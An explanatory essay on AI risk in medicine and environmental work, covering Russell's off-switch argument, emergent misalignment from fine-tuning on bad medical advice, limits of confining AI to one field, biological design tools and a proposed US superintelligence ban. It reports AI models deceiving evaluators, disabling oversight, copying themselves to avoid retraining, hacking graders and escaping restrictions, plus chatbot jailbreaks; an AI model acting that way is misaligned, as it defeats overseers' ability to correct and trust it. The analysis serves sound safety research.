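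As Bengio also warned, almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Russell points out that a machine told to fetch coffee will fail if someone turns it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable its off switch. A machine told to cure cancer has the same reason. If a system is scored only on reducing pollution, an inspector who might shut it down is an obstacle to a better score.

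This argument is strongest for a system that plans far ahead, has a goal it can never finish and is able to gain power. It is weak for a program that marks tumours on scans, because no mark could give the program more power, and for a cooling controller that can only choose from a fixed list of safe settings. Even a very capable system might do better by cooperating if trying to gain power would probably fail and lead people to shut it down. The argument shows that good goals can reward seeking power, but not how often a real system would seek it.

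### Machines that are unsure of the goal

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the problem to how engineers have defined AI. In what he calls the standard model, people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but much less well for recommending medical treatment, because the machine cannot start with information about what the patient, the family, the doctors, the insurer and the taxpayers want. One patient with advanced cancer may want every possible month of life, while another would rather stop treatment and go home. A system designed to maximise survival would serve the second patient badly.

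Russell would replace the fixed objective with three principles, listed in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. It learns about them from what people do and say. An instruction such as "cure cancer quickly" would then be evidence of what people want, but not a complete description of it.

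Such a machine would ask before acting because asking gives a better result on average. Suppose an AI adviser is considering a harsh course of chemotherapy. The treatment is worth 10 points if the patient would want it and −20 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the adviser is 70% sure that the patient would want it, treating without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the adviser asks first, it treats only if the patient wants treatment, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

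| Average value | Adviser is 70% sure | Adviser is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Treat without asking | 1 | 9.7 |
| Ask a patient who always answers correctly | 7 | 9.9 |
| Ask a patient who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | 5.7 | 8.9 |

If *U* is the unknown value of an action to a person who never makes mistakes, asking that person first is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). That is never less than the value of acting without asking or of doing nothing. An off switch works the same way, since a person who reaches for it is telling the machine that *U* is negative. Russell reports that a machine uncertain about human preferences therefore never loses by letting people switch it off.

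In the last row of the table, where the adviser is 99% sure and the patient sometimes answers wrongly, the adviser scores better by ignoring the patient. The protection therefore depends on the machine staying suitably uncertain and on how much weight it gives people's judgement. The calculation also leaves out the value patients place on making the decision themselves. A machine that had learned this value would ask them more often.

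The machine's starting assumptions are hard to choose. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* retells an example of Russell's in which a robot learns that a person values paperclips at 80 cents, when in fact the person values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that the value might depend on the day, no amount of evidence would teach it that. But if it considered every possible pattern, it could learn only what the person wanted at one moment. An AI medical adviser would have the same trouble with a patient who wants treatment on good days and refuses it on bad ones.

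People's behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what they want. A patient who stops taking a drug may dislike its side effects, be unable to afford it or forget. Russell lists people's irrationality among the unsolved problems, along with how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Making a machine uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the second problem, because even with complete information about what the patient and the insurer wanted, it would still need a rule for when they disagreed.

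A machine built to satisfy people's preferences could also do so by changing those preferences. For example, an AI adviser could satisfy both patients and their insurer by persuading every patient to want the cheapest drug. In environmental work, a machine that learns only from people would protect fish only as far as living people care about them, and it couldn't learn anything from people who are not yet born.

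In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell said he thought people could make superintelligent AI safe, but that "it's not the path we're following".

### Would an intelligent machine make such a mistake?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, objected to another of Russell's environmental examples, in which a machine told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could be far better than people at "general wisdom and social skills" and still lack common sense. She argued that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and social life, and doubted that engineers could build intelligence without them. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals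 by living in human society, and its common sense and values would restrain how it pursued them. She acknowledged that she could not prove this.

David Leslie, who reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Nature*, praised the book's account of how people misuse AI today but thought its idea of intelligence was inconsistent. Russell treats intelligence as skill at achieving objectives, and Leslie saw little intelligence in a machine that would suffocate humanity to fix the oceans. Leslie also thought Russell neglected the good AI already does in fields such as disease detection and disaster relief.

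Russell does not seem to have answered either critic directly, but his other work suggests a reply. In the interview with Pomeroy, he said that people who ask for a cup of coffee don't mean that nothing else in the universe matters. A human helper understands this and checks before doing anything drastic, but a machine with a fixed objective has no reason to check. The machine may understand that people need oxygen, but if oxygen isn't part of its objective, that knowledge won't change its plan. Aguirre makes the same distinction when he compares AI to psychopaths who know what other people consider wrong but don't care.

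This argument answers Leslie's point about intelligence well, because a machine that can invent the catalyst is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Russell also agrees that the definition is a bad one for machines, and he intends his remedy to replace it. The argument answers Mitchell less well. She predicts that engineers will not be able to build a machine with great general ability and a goal cut off from everything else it has learned.

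The behaviour of current AI models supports part of each view. Mitchell was right that machines could pick up common sense without anyone writing it down. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a hospital's chatbot does not need a special rule against giving patients tumours. Today's models are therefore less likely to misread a request in the way Russell's examples describe. But Mitchell also wrote in 2019 that general intelligence would take many decades, if not centuries, and that machines were far below people outside narrow tasks such as chess. AI has since outscored doctors on difficult written cases, so there may be much less time than she expected to find out whether she is right about values.

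Other evidence suggests that knowing what people want is not enough to make a system safe. Aguirre reports that models under test have deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight and copied themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. The OpenAI agents that Amodei described in September 2026 tried to hack the program grading their work, which can raise a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, even leading models often acted unsafely when they had no safe way to carry out a request. These models could probably have explained why their actions were wrong. All of these cases were far smaller in scale than Russell's stories, and researchers had designed many of the tests to elicit misbehavior.

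According to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, Mitchell expects intelligent systems to learn ethics as they develop, but acknowledges a serious risk that they will reach their goals in ways their programmers did not expect or want. She does not think this risk threatens human survival.

### Models trained on bad medical advice

Experiments since 2025 suggest that it can be easy to change a model's values without making it less capable, which should be hard if values came automatically with general ability. The experiments use fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies often adapt general models to medicine this way.

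In the first experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad example makes the model misaligned much more widely.

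Researchers at OpenAI extended the experiment to medicine in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned models on one kind of answer from one field and tested them on other subjects.

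Training on wrong answers from any of the fields, including health and car maintenance, made the models misaligned to a similar degree, and more so than training on insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying for medicine because a reviewer checking the training data is more likely to miss subtle errors.

Turner and colleagues created another widely used set of bad medical advice, along with sets of risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They reported in 2025 that models trained on these sets gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. Such models may recommend self-harm or say they want to take over the world. Nearly all the answers were still coherent, so the training had changed the models' apparent values without removing their ability to hold a conversation.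 This is evidence that ability and good values can be separated, at least in language models.

The most important experimental control is training on correct answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment, so fine-tuning alone, even on medicine, is not enough to make a model misaligned. Researchers have also found the effect in several model families and with different fine-tuning methods, so it is not specific to GPT-4o.

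### Why bad advice might spread

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who wrote its training text. When developers train it to give dangerous medical advice, it could fit the examples by learning the narrow rule "give bad advice about health", or by shifting towards imitating someone who wishes people harm. The second change would also affect its answers about money, politics and everything else.

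*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes a similar effect that involves no malice. Models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they were living in it, even on other subjects. The OpenAI researchers also found more direct evidence inside the misaligned models, in a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. They could make the misalignment worse by strengthening this pattern and reduce it by weakening the pattern. A few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

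Researchers have tried several ways to prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether earlier training could protect a model. It compared four models trained on different kinds of text about AI, including one trained on extra text about AI that behaves well. That model behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

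Stopping the fine-tuning early avoided misalignment entirely in most cases in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), while the model kept over 90% of its performance on the new task. Medical advice was an exception. The misalignment appeared early, and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task. This may be because reckless advice to a patient is openly harmful, while insecure code has little obvious connection with the questions used to test a model's values.

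Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data may help more. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on each of the three sets of bad advice, with ordinary chat as half of the training data. Only one of the six resulting models, trained on risky financial advice, was significantly misaligned, in 18% (±8 points) of its answers. The two trained on bad medical advice showed negligible misalignment on other subjects. They could still have given bad medical advice, so preventing wider misalignment this way does not make a medical product safe.

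### What this means for sound medical data

These experiments don't show that training a model on medicine makes it dangerous. The researchers deliberately wrote the bad advice, and training on correct answers did not have the same effect. Fine-tuning a hospital's model on accurate records and current guidelines is much closer to training on the correct answers than to training on the bad advice.

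Real medical data contain outdated treatments, copying errors and doctors' mistakes, but far fewer than a dataset in which every answer is wrong. If models become misaligned because the examples suggest a malicious adviser, honest mistakes scattered among good answers should matter less. These experiments did not test that, and the result for subtly wrong answers is a reason to test it. A more likely danger is that someone deliberately adds bad advice to a company's training data, and the damage could extend beyond medicine.

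The experiments also tested what models said, mostly in reply to short written questions, and many of the models were small or are now old. A harmful answer to a question about ruling the world suggests that a hospital should test a fine-tuned model on topics outside medicine too, but it is not evidence that the model would try to rule the world. The hospital would need to check for factual errors separately, because only 5 of the 15 affected cases in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

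## Can an AI system be confined to one field?

In the fine-tuning experiments, models trained on bad medical advice also gave harmful answers about other subjects. They could do this only because a model adapted to medicine keeps most of what it learned before. Suleyman expects domain-specific systems to be easier to contain, which is plausible for a medical system that has only medical abilities, but many medical products of 2026 run on models that can do far more. Even some systems that do only one job could help someone make a weapon.

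### Three kinds of restriction

A developer can train a system on one kind of task, build a single-purpose product on a general-purpose model, or limit what the system can access and do.

Narrow training restricts the system's abilities. A program that has learned only to mark tumours on mammograms can't read a request to do something else. This is the best protection against unwanted abilities outside the field, but it doesn't prevent dangerous abilities inside it. Further training can also undo the restriction.

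Product limits restrict how people can use a model that has many other abilities. A hospital might tell a general chatbot to discuss only medicine and add filters that block other requests. These limits are enough for a patient who idly asks for a recipe, but much less effective against someone who keeps trying. In 2023, visitors to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, to write computer code, and one visitor got it to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for a dollar.

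Suppose a hospital's filters block 99% of attempts to get forbidden help, and that each attempt has the same independent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. A real attacker would learn from each failure and might need fewer. The hospital can close the accounts of people who keep triggering the filters, but this works only if the attacker has no other way to reach the model. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, an attacker can run it without the hospital's instructions or filters.

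Limits on tools and permissions restrict what a system can affect. If a hospital lets a scheduling agent change appointments but not prescriptions, the agent can't change a dose even if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it. These limits fail when people set them up wrongly or when the agent finds a way around them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which its models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a case in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took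 nearly two weeks to notice.

| Restriction | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | Abilities outside the field | The field itself includes dangerous knowledge, or someone trains the model further |
| Product limits | Casual use for other purposes | A persistent user gets past them, or someone obtains the underlying model |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Direct damage to other systems | Someone sets them up wrongly, or the agent finds a way around them |

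A chatbot can give someone dangerous information without using any tools, so even perfect limits on its permissions do not prevent this. Product limits and permission limits therefore work best together.

### What medical products run on

Suleyman describes Microsoft's diagnostic system as a "narrower form of domain specific superintelligence". However, most of the system's ability comes from a general-purpose language model, so its abilities extend beyond diagnosis.

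Other leading products have the same design. Penda's AI Consult used GPT-4o, and Google has built versions of its diagnostic system AMIE on its general Gemini models. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched health-care products that run on their general models. Anthropic's product connects its chatbot, Claude, to medical databases such as the list of diagnosis codes that American hospitals use. These products are medical mostly because of the instructions, data and checks around the model. Programs that read scans, such as Transpara and Paige's prostate software, differ because each does one job with one kind of image.

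Companies use general models partly because they do well on medical tests. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4, a general model, by changing only how they prompted it, without training it further on medicine.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by testing seven medical language models against the general models they were built from. When each model was given three worked examples first, the medical version was better in 12.1% of the comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. The medical training mostly added little, presumably because the general models had already been trained on a great deal of medical text.

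Products that doctors pay for have not clearly done better than general models. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 test items to two popular clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and to three general models. The general models scored higher, and GPT-5 scored highest. Some of the items came from a test that OpenAI designed, which may have favoured its model. The clinical assistants also cite published evidence, which helps doctors check an answer but may earn few marks on a test.

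Specialised training helps more with images. Google trained its general model Gemma on medical data to make MedGemma, which was 15.5% to 18.1% better than Gemma at classifying findings on chest X-rays. But general models are also getting better at reading scans. On *Radiology's Last Exam*, a 2025 test of 50 difficult scans, radiologists scored 83% and GPT-5 scored 30%. Within about three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51%.

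MedGemma's developers also reported, as an advantage, that it kept Gemma's general abilities. These abilities are useful to a hospital that wants a model to write clear letters, but they also mean that medical training has not confined the model to medicine.

A developer could instead train a language model only on medical text. Stanford researchers trained BioMedLM on biomedical papers, and it scored 50.3% on licensing-exam questions in 2022. It was far smaller than GPT-4, which accounts for some of the difference in their scores. But a larger version would not necessarily be safe, because biomedical papers also cover subjects that could be used to hurt people, such as poisons, viruses and the psychology of persuasion.

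### Why weather and protein models are different

The case for confinement is much stronger for a weather model such as ECMWF's AIFS. It takes in and puts out only numbers that describe the weather, so nobody can ask it about chemistry or give it access to a bank. AlphaFold is similar, because it can only produce the shape of a molecule. Both the training of these models and the form of their inputs and outputs restrict what they can do, so they don't depend on a filter to refuse unsuitable requests.

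An AI system confined to one field can still take on more tasks within it. In *A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025), Bodnar and colleagues trained a model called Aurora on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. These tasks had previously needed separate models. Aurora cannot write, plan or use a computer, so it is hard to see how it could escape human control.

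But the restriction disappears if a general-purpose agent operates the narrow model. An agent that can write code could run AlphaFold, read its output and decide which molecule to try next. The combined system has AlphaFold's skill and the agent's autonomy and breadth. To know what its AI can do, a hospital or laboratory therefore has to assess all the connected parts together.

### Biological design tools

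Some narrow models are dangerous without an agent. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that many serious harms from AI would not require general intelligence, though losing control of it would. For example, an expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model with strong abilities in biology. Because AI has improved unevenly, Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

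In 2023, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two ways AI could add to this danger. Chatbots might help people with little training do what experts can already do, and biological design tools might let experts make something more harmful than they could before. A rule that covers only general-purpose models would address the first but could miss the second.

The best-known demonstration is in chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise with software that the researchers' company used to find medicines. They normally used it to avoid toxic molecules, but a conference on weapons control prompted them to check whether someone could misuse it to find such molecules. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known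 chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. Making such a substance would also take skill, equipment and ingredients that governments control. But the exercise showed that the knowledge used to make medicines safer can also be used to design toxic molecules.

In 2025, researchers in California used AI to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The sponsors of a US bill to ban superintelligent AI cite AI's ability to create new viruses as evidence that it could help produce biological weapons.

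### Safeguards and access

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a design tool. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, trained it without data on viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. This narrows the model within biology, but also makes it less useful to scientists who study those viruses to design vaccines. Because the model is public, other people can train it further, and researchers have reported that this can restore some of the missing ability.

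Developers can also control who uses the tool. DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, then let academic researchers apply for the model itself. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can check who its users are, record what they do and cut them off. It loses these powers when it publishes the model. In a 2025 index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two research organisations, assessed 57 leading biological tools and put 13 in the highest category of concern. Eight of those were fully open. Epoch AI, a research group, found that only 3% of the 375 biological models it surveyed had any safeguards.

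Many scientists object to restricting access to the tools. Open models let other laboratories check results and researchers at poorer universities work on local diseases without asking a foreign company for permission. Since most tools would not help an attacker, some biosecurity researchers propose restricting only the most dangerous models and the small share of biological data needed to build them.

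Companies that make DNA provide a further check, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone. Many laboratories order DNA from these companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. This protects people even when the design tool has no safeguards, but AI can also weaken the check. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-altered versions of harmful proteins. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers kept the sensitive details out of the published paper, and an independent biosecurity organisation decides who may see them.

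Screening is not legally required everywhere. A 2024 US policy would have required federally funded laboratories to buy from companies that screen their orders, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it. British guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission included mandatory checks in a proposed biotechnology law. Until most countries require screening, an attacker can look for a company that doesn't do it.

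### How much risk do the tools add?

Experts disagree mainly about whether knowledge or laboratory work is the harder part of making a weapon. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that AI tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch, partly because there was too little data to train them. They also emphasised that someone would still have to make and test any design. The bacterial viruses that appeared six months later weaken the conclusion that AI could not design a new virus, although a virus that infects bacteria is much simpler than one that could cause a human epidemic.

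A laboratory trial supports the second point. The research group Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of biological tasks over eight weeks, some with chatbots from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Among the chatbot users, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, so the chatbots did not measurably help people finish. The chatbot users did seem to get somewhat further on several steps.

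The trial is somewhat reassuring about novices, but it did not test experts with design tools, the combination Transformer warns about. No ethical trial could test whether experts could build a worse weapon with AI. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. It seems reasonable to screen DNA orders and restrict the few most dangerous tools before the argument is settled, because an epidemic could be so severe and both measures would hinder ordinary medical research fairly little.

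### The locations of rare animals

Conservation has a smaller version of the same problem. A program that recognises animals in photographs can help rangers find the last rhinos in a reserve, and poachers want the same information. Confining the program to this one task doesn't remove the danger, because the danger comes from doing the task correctly.

This problem is older than AI. In *Do not publish* (2017), the ecologists David Lindenmayer and Ben Scheele warned that collectors had used scientific papers to find newly described reptiles. In 2013, someone tried to break into an email account that received location data from a tiger's tracking collar in India. AI makes such searches faster and larger, since it can scan millions of public photographs for a valuable species. General-purpose models can also often use the plants and landforms in the background of a photograph to guess where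 it was taken. Removing the coordinates is therefore a weaker safeguard than it used to be.

The website iNaturalist, where people share sightings of wildlife, hides the exact locations of many threatened species. It instead shows a random point within an area that measures about 22 km across near the equator. Conservation groups can similarly give exact locations to rangers, approximate ones to researchers and none to the public. But an official who does not know that a rare orchid grows in a valley may approve a road through it, so giving access to people with a good reason to know is usually better than deleting the data.

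### A ban based on breadth

A bill before the US Congress is meant to separate acceptable from unacceptable AI mainly by how broad its abilities are. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill remains in committee. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

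Within three weeks, the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of its target. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives the version from when they announced the bill, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the version from when they introduced it.

| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with people | Matches or exceeds theirs | Exceeds theirs |
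| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Banned whatever its breadth | AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The first version could have covered the leading models of 2026, which already match people at a wide range of tasks. The second is stricter, but both summaries leave unclear which people to compare the AI with and how to count domains. A model might exceed an average adult in most fields but the best specialists in only a few. The answer could also depend on whether medicine counts as one domain or each speciality counts separately.

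The sponsors mention no exemption for medicine, environmental work or narrow AI in their summaries. The ban on superintelligence would not cover narrow systems because they do not meet the definition. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

Another part of the bill applies to AI systems regardless of their breadth. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), this part lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Others, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to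 modify the system's own functions.

On these descriptions, the bill would treat medical and environmental systems very differently.

| System | Superintelligence? | Precursor characteristic? |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | No | No |
| Weather model | No | No |
| Biological design tool | No | Possibly, if it could help design a weapon |
| Hospital chatbot on a leading general model | Depends on how one counts domains | Probably, given what the sponsors say about current models |

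The third row shows a strength of the bill, because a test of breadth alone would miss dangerous biological tools. The last row is harder for the sponsors. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. If that description is accurate, the bill would ban models that leading laboratories already use. Telling such a model to discuss only medicine would not obviously make it legal, because it would still have the forbidden abilities.

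Tom's Guide interprets the bill less strictly and expects that it would not automatically ban every existing chatbot. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, so a developer might be able to keep a model by removing its forbidden capabilities. Removal would be difficult if the same programming skill is used for both ordinary software work and hacking.

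### Would a ban delay medical advances?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank that generally favours innovation over regulation. Responding to the bill's announcement, its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. He argued that a ban would give up much of this progress because of predictions about what AI might become, and that safety research should continue alongside development. He also argued that China would not stop developing AI, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger.

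Some people who worry about AI also have doubts about the proposal. *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile article on the conservative website RedState, quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus calling a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad", though he found parts of the proposal defensible. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

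Casar says the bill leaves room for AI in medicine. Roll Call reports that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Other supporters accept that superintelligence might bring great benefits but consider the gamble too dangerous. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be "playing such games". On China, Sanders pointed to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. The bill would make an international ban a goal of U.S. policy.

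Both sides leave out the distinction that matters most for patients, between specialized tools and products built on general models. Castro does not identify any medical advance that needs AI broader than the bill allows. Scan readers, heart-recording alerts and weather models could probably keep improving under it. But Casar has not explained what would happen to medical products that run on leading general models, which include most of the highest-scoring diagnostic and advisory systems. A pause would at least delay better versions of these products, and the ban on precursor characteristics might remove the models they use now.

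In November, Casar called for a narrower bill aimed at AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans, according to Reason. A ban on using AI to build better AI would leave most medical uses alone. But a ban on every model capable of doing so would have the same problem as the broader bill, because a hospital's chatbot and a laboratory's automated researcher can run on the same model.
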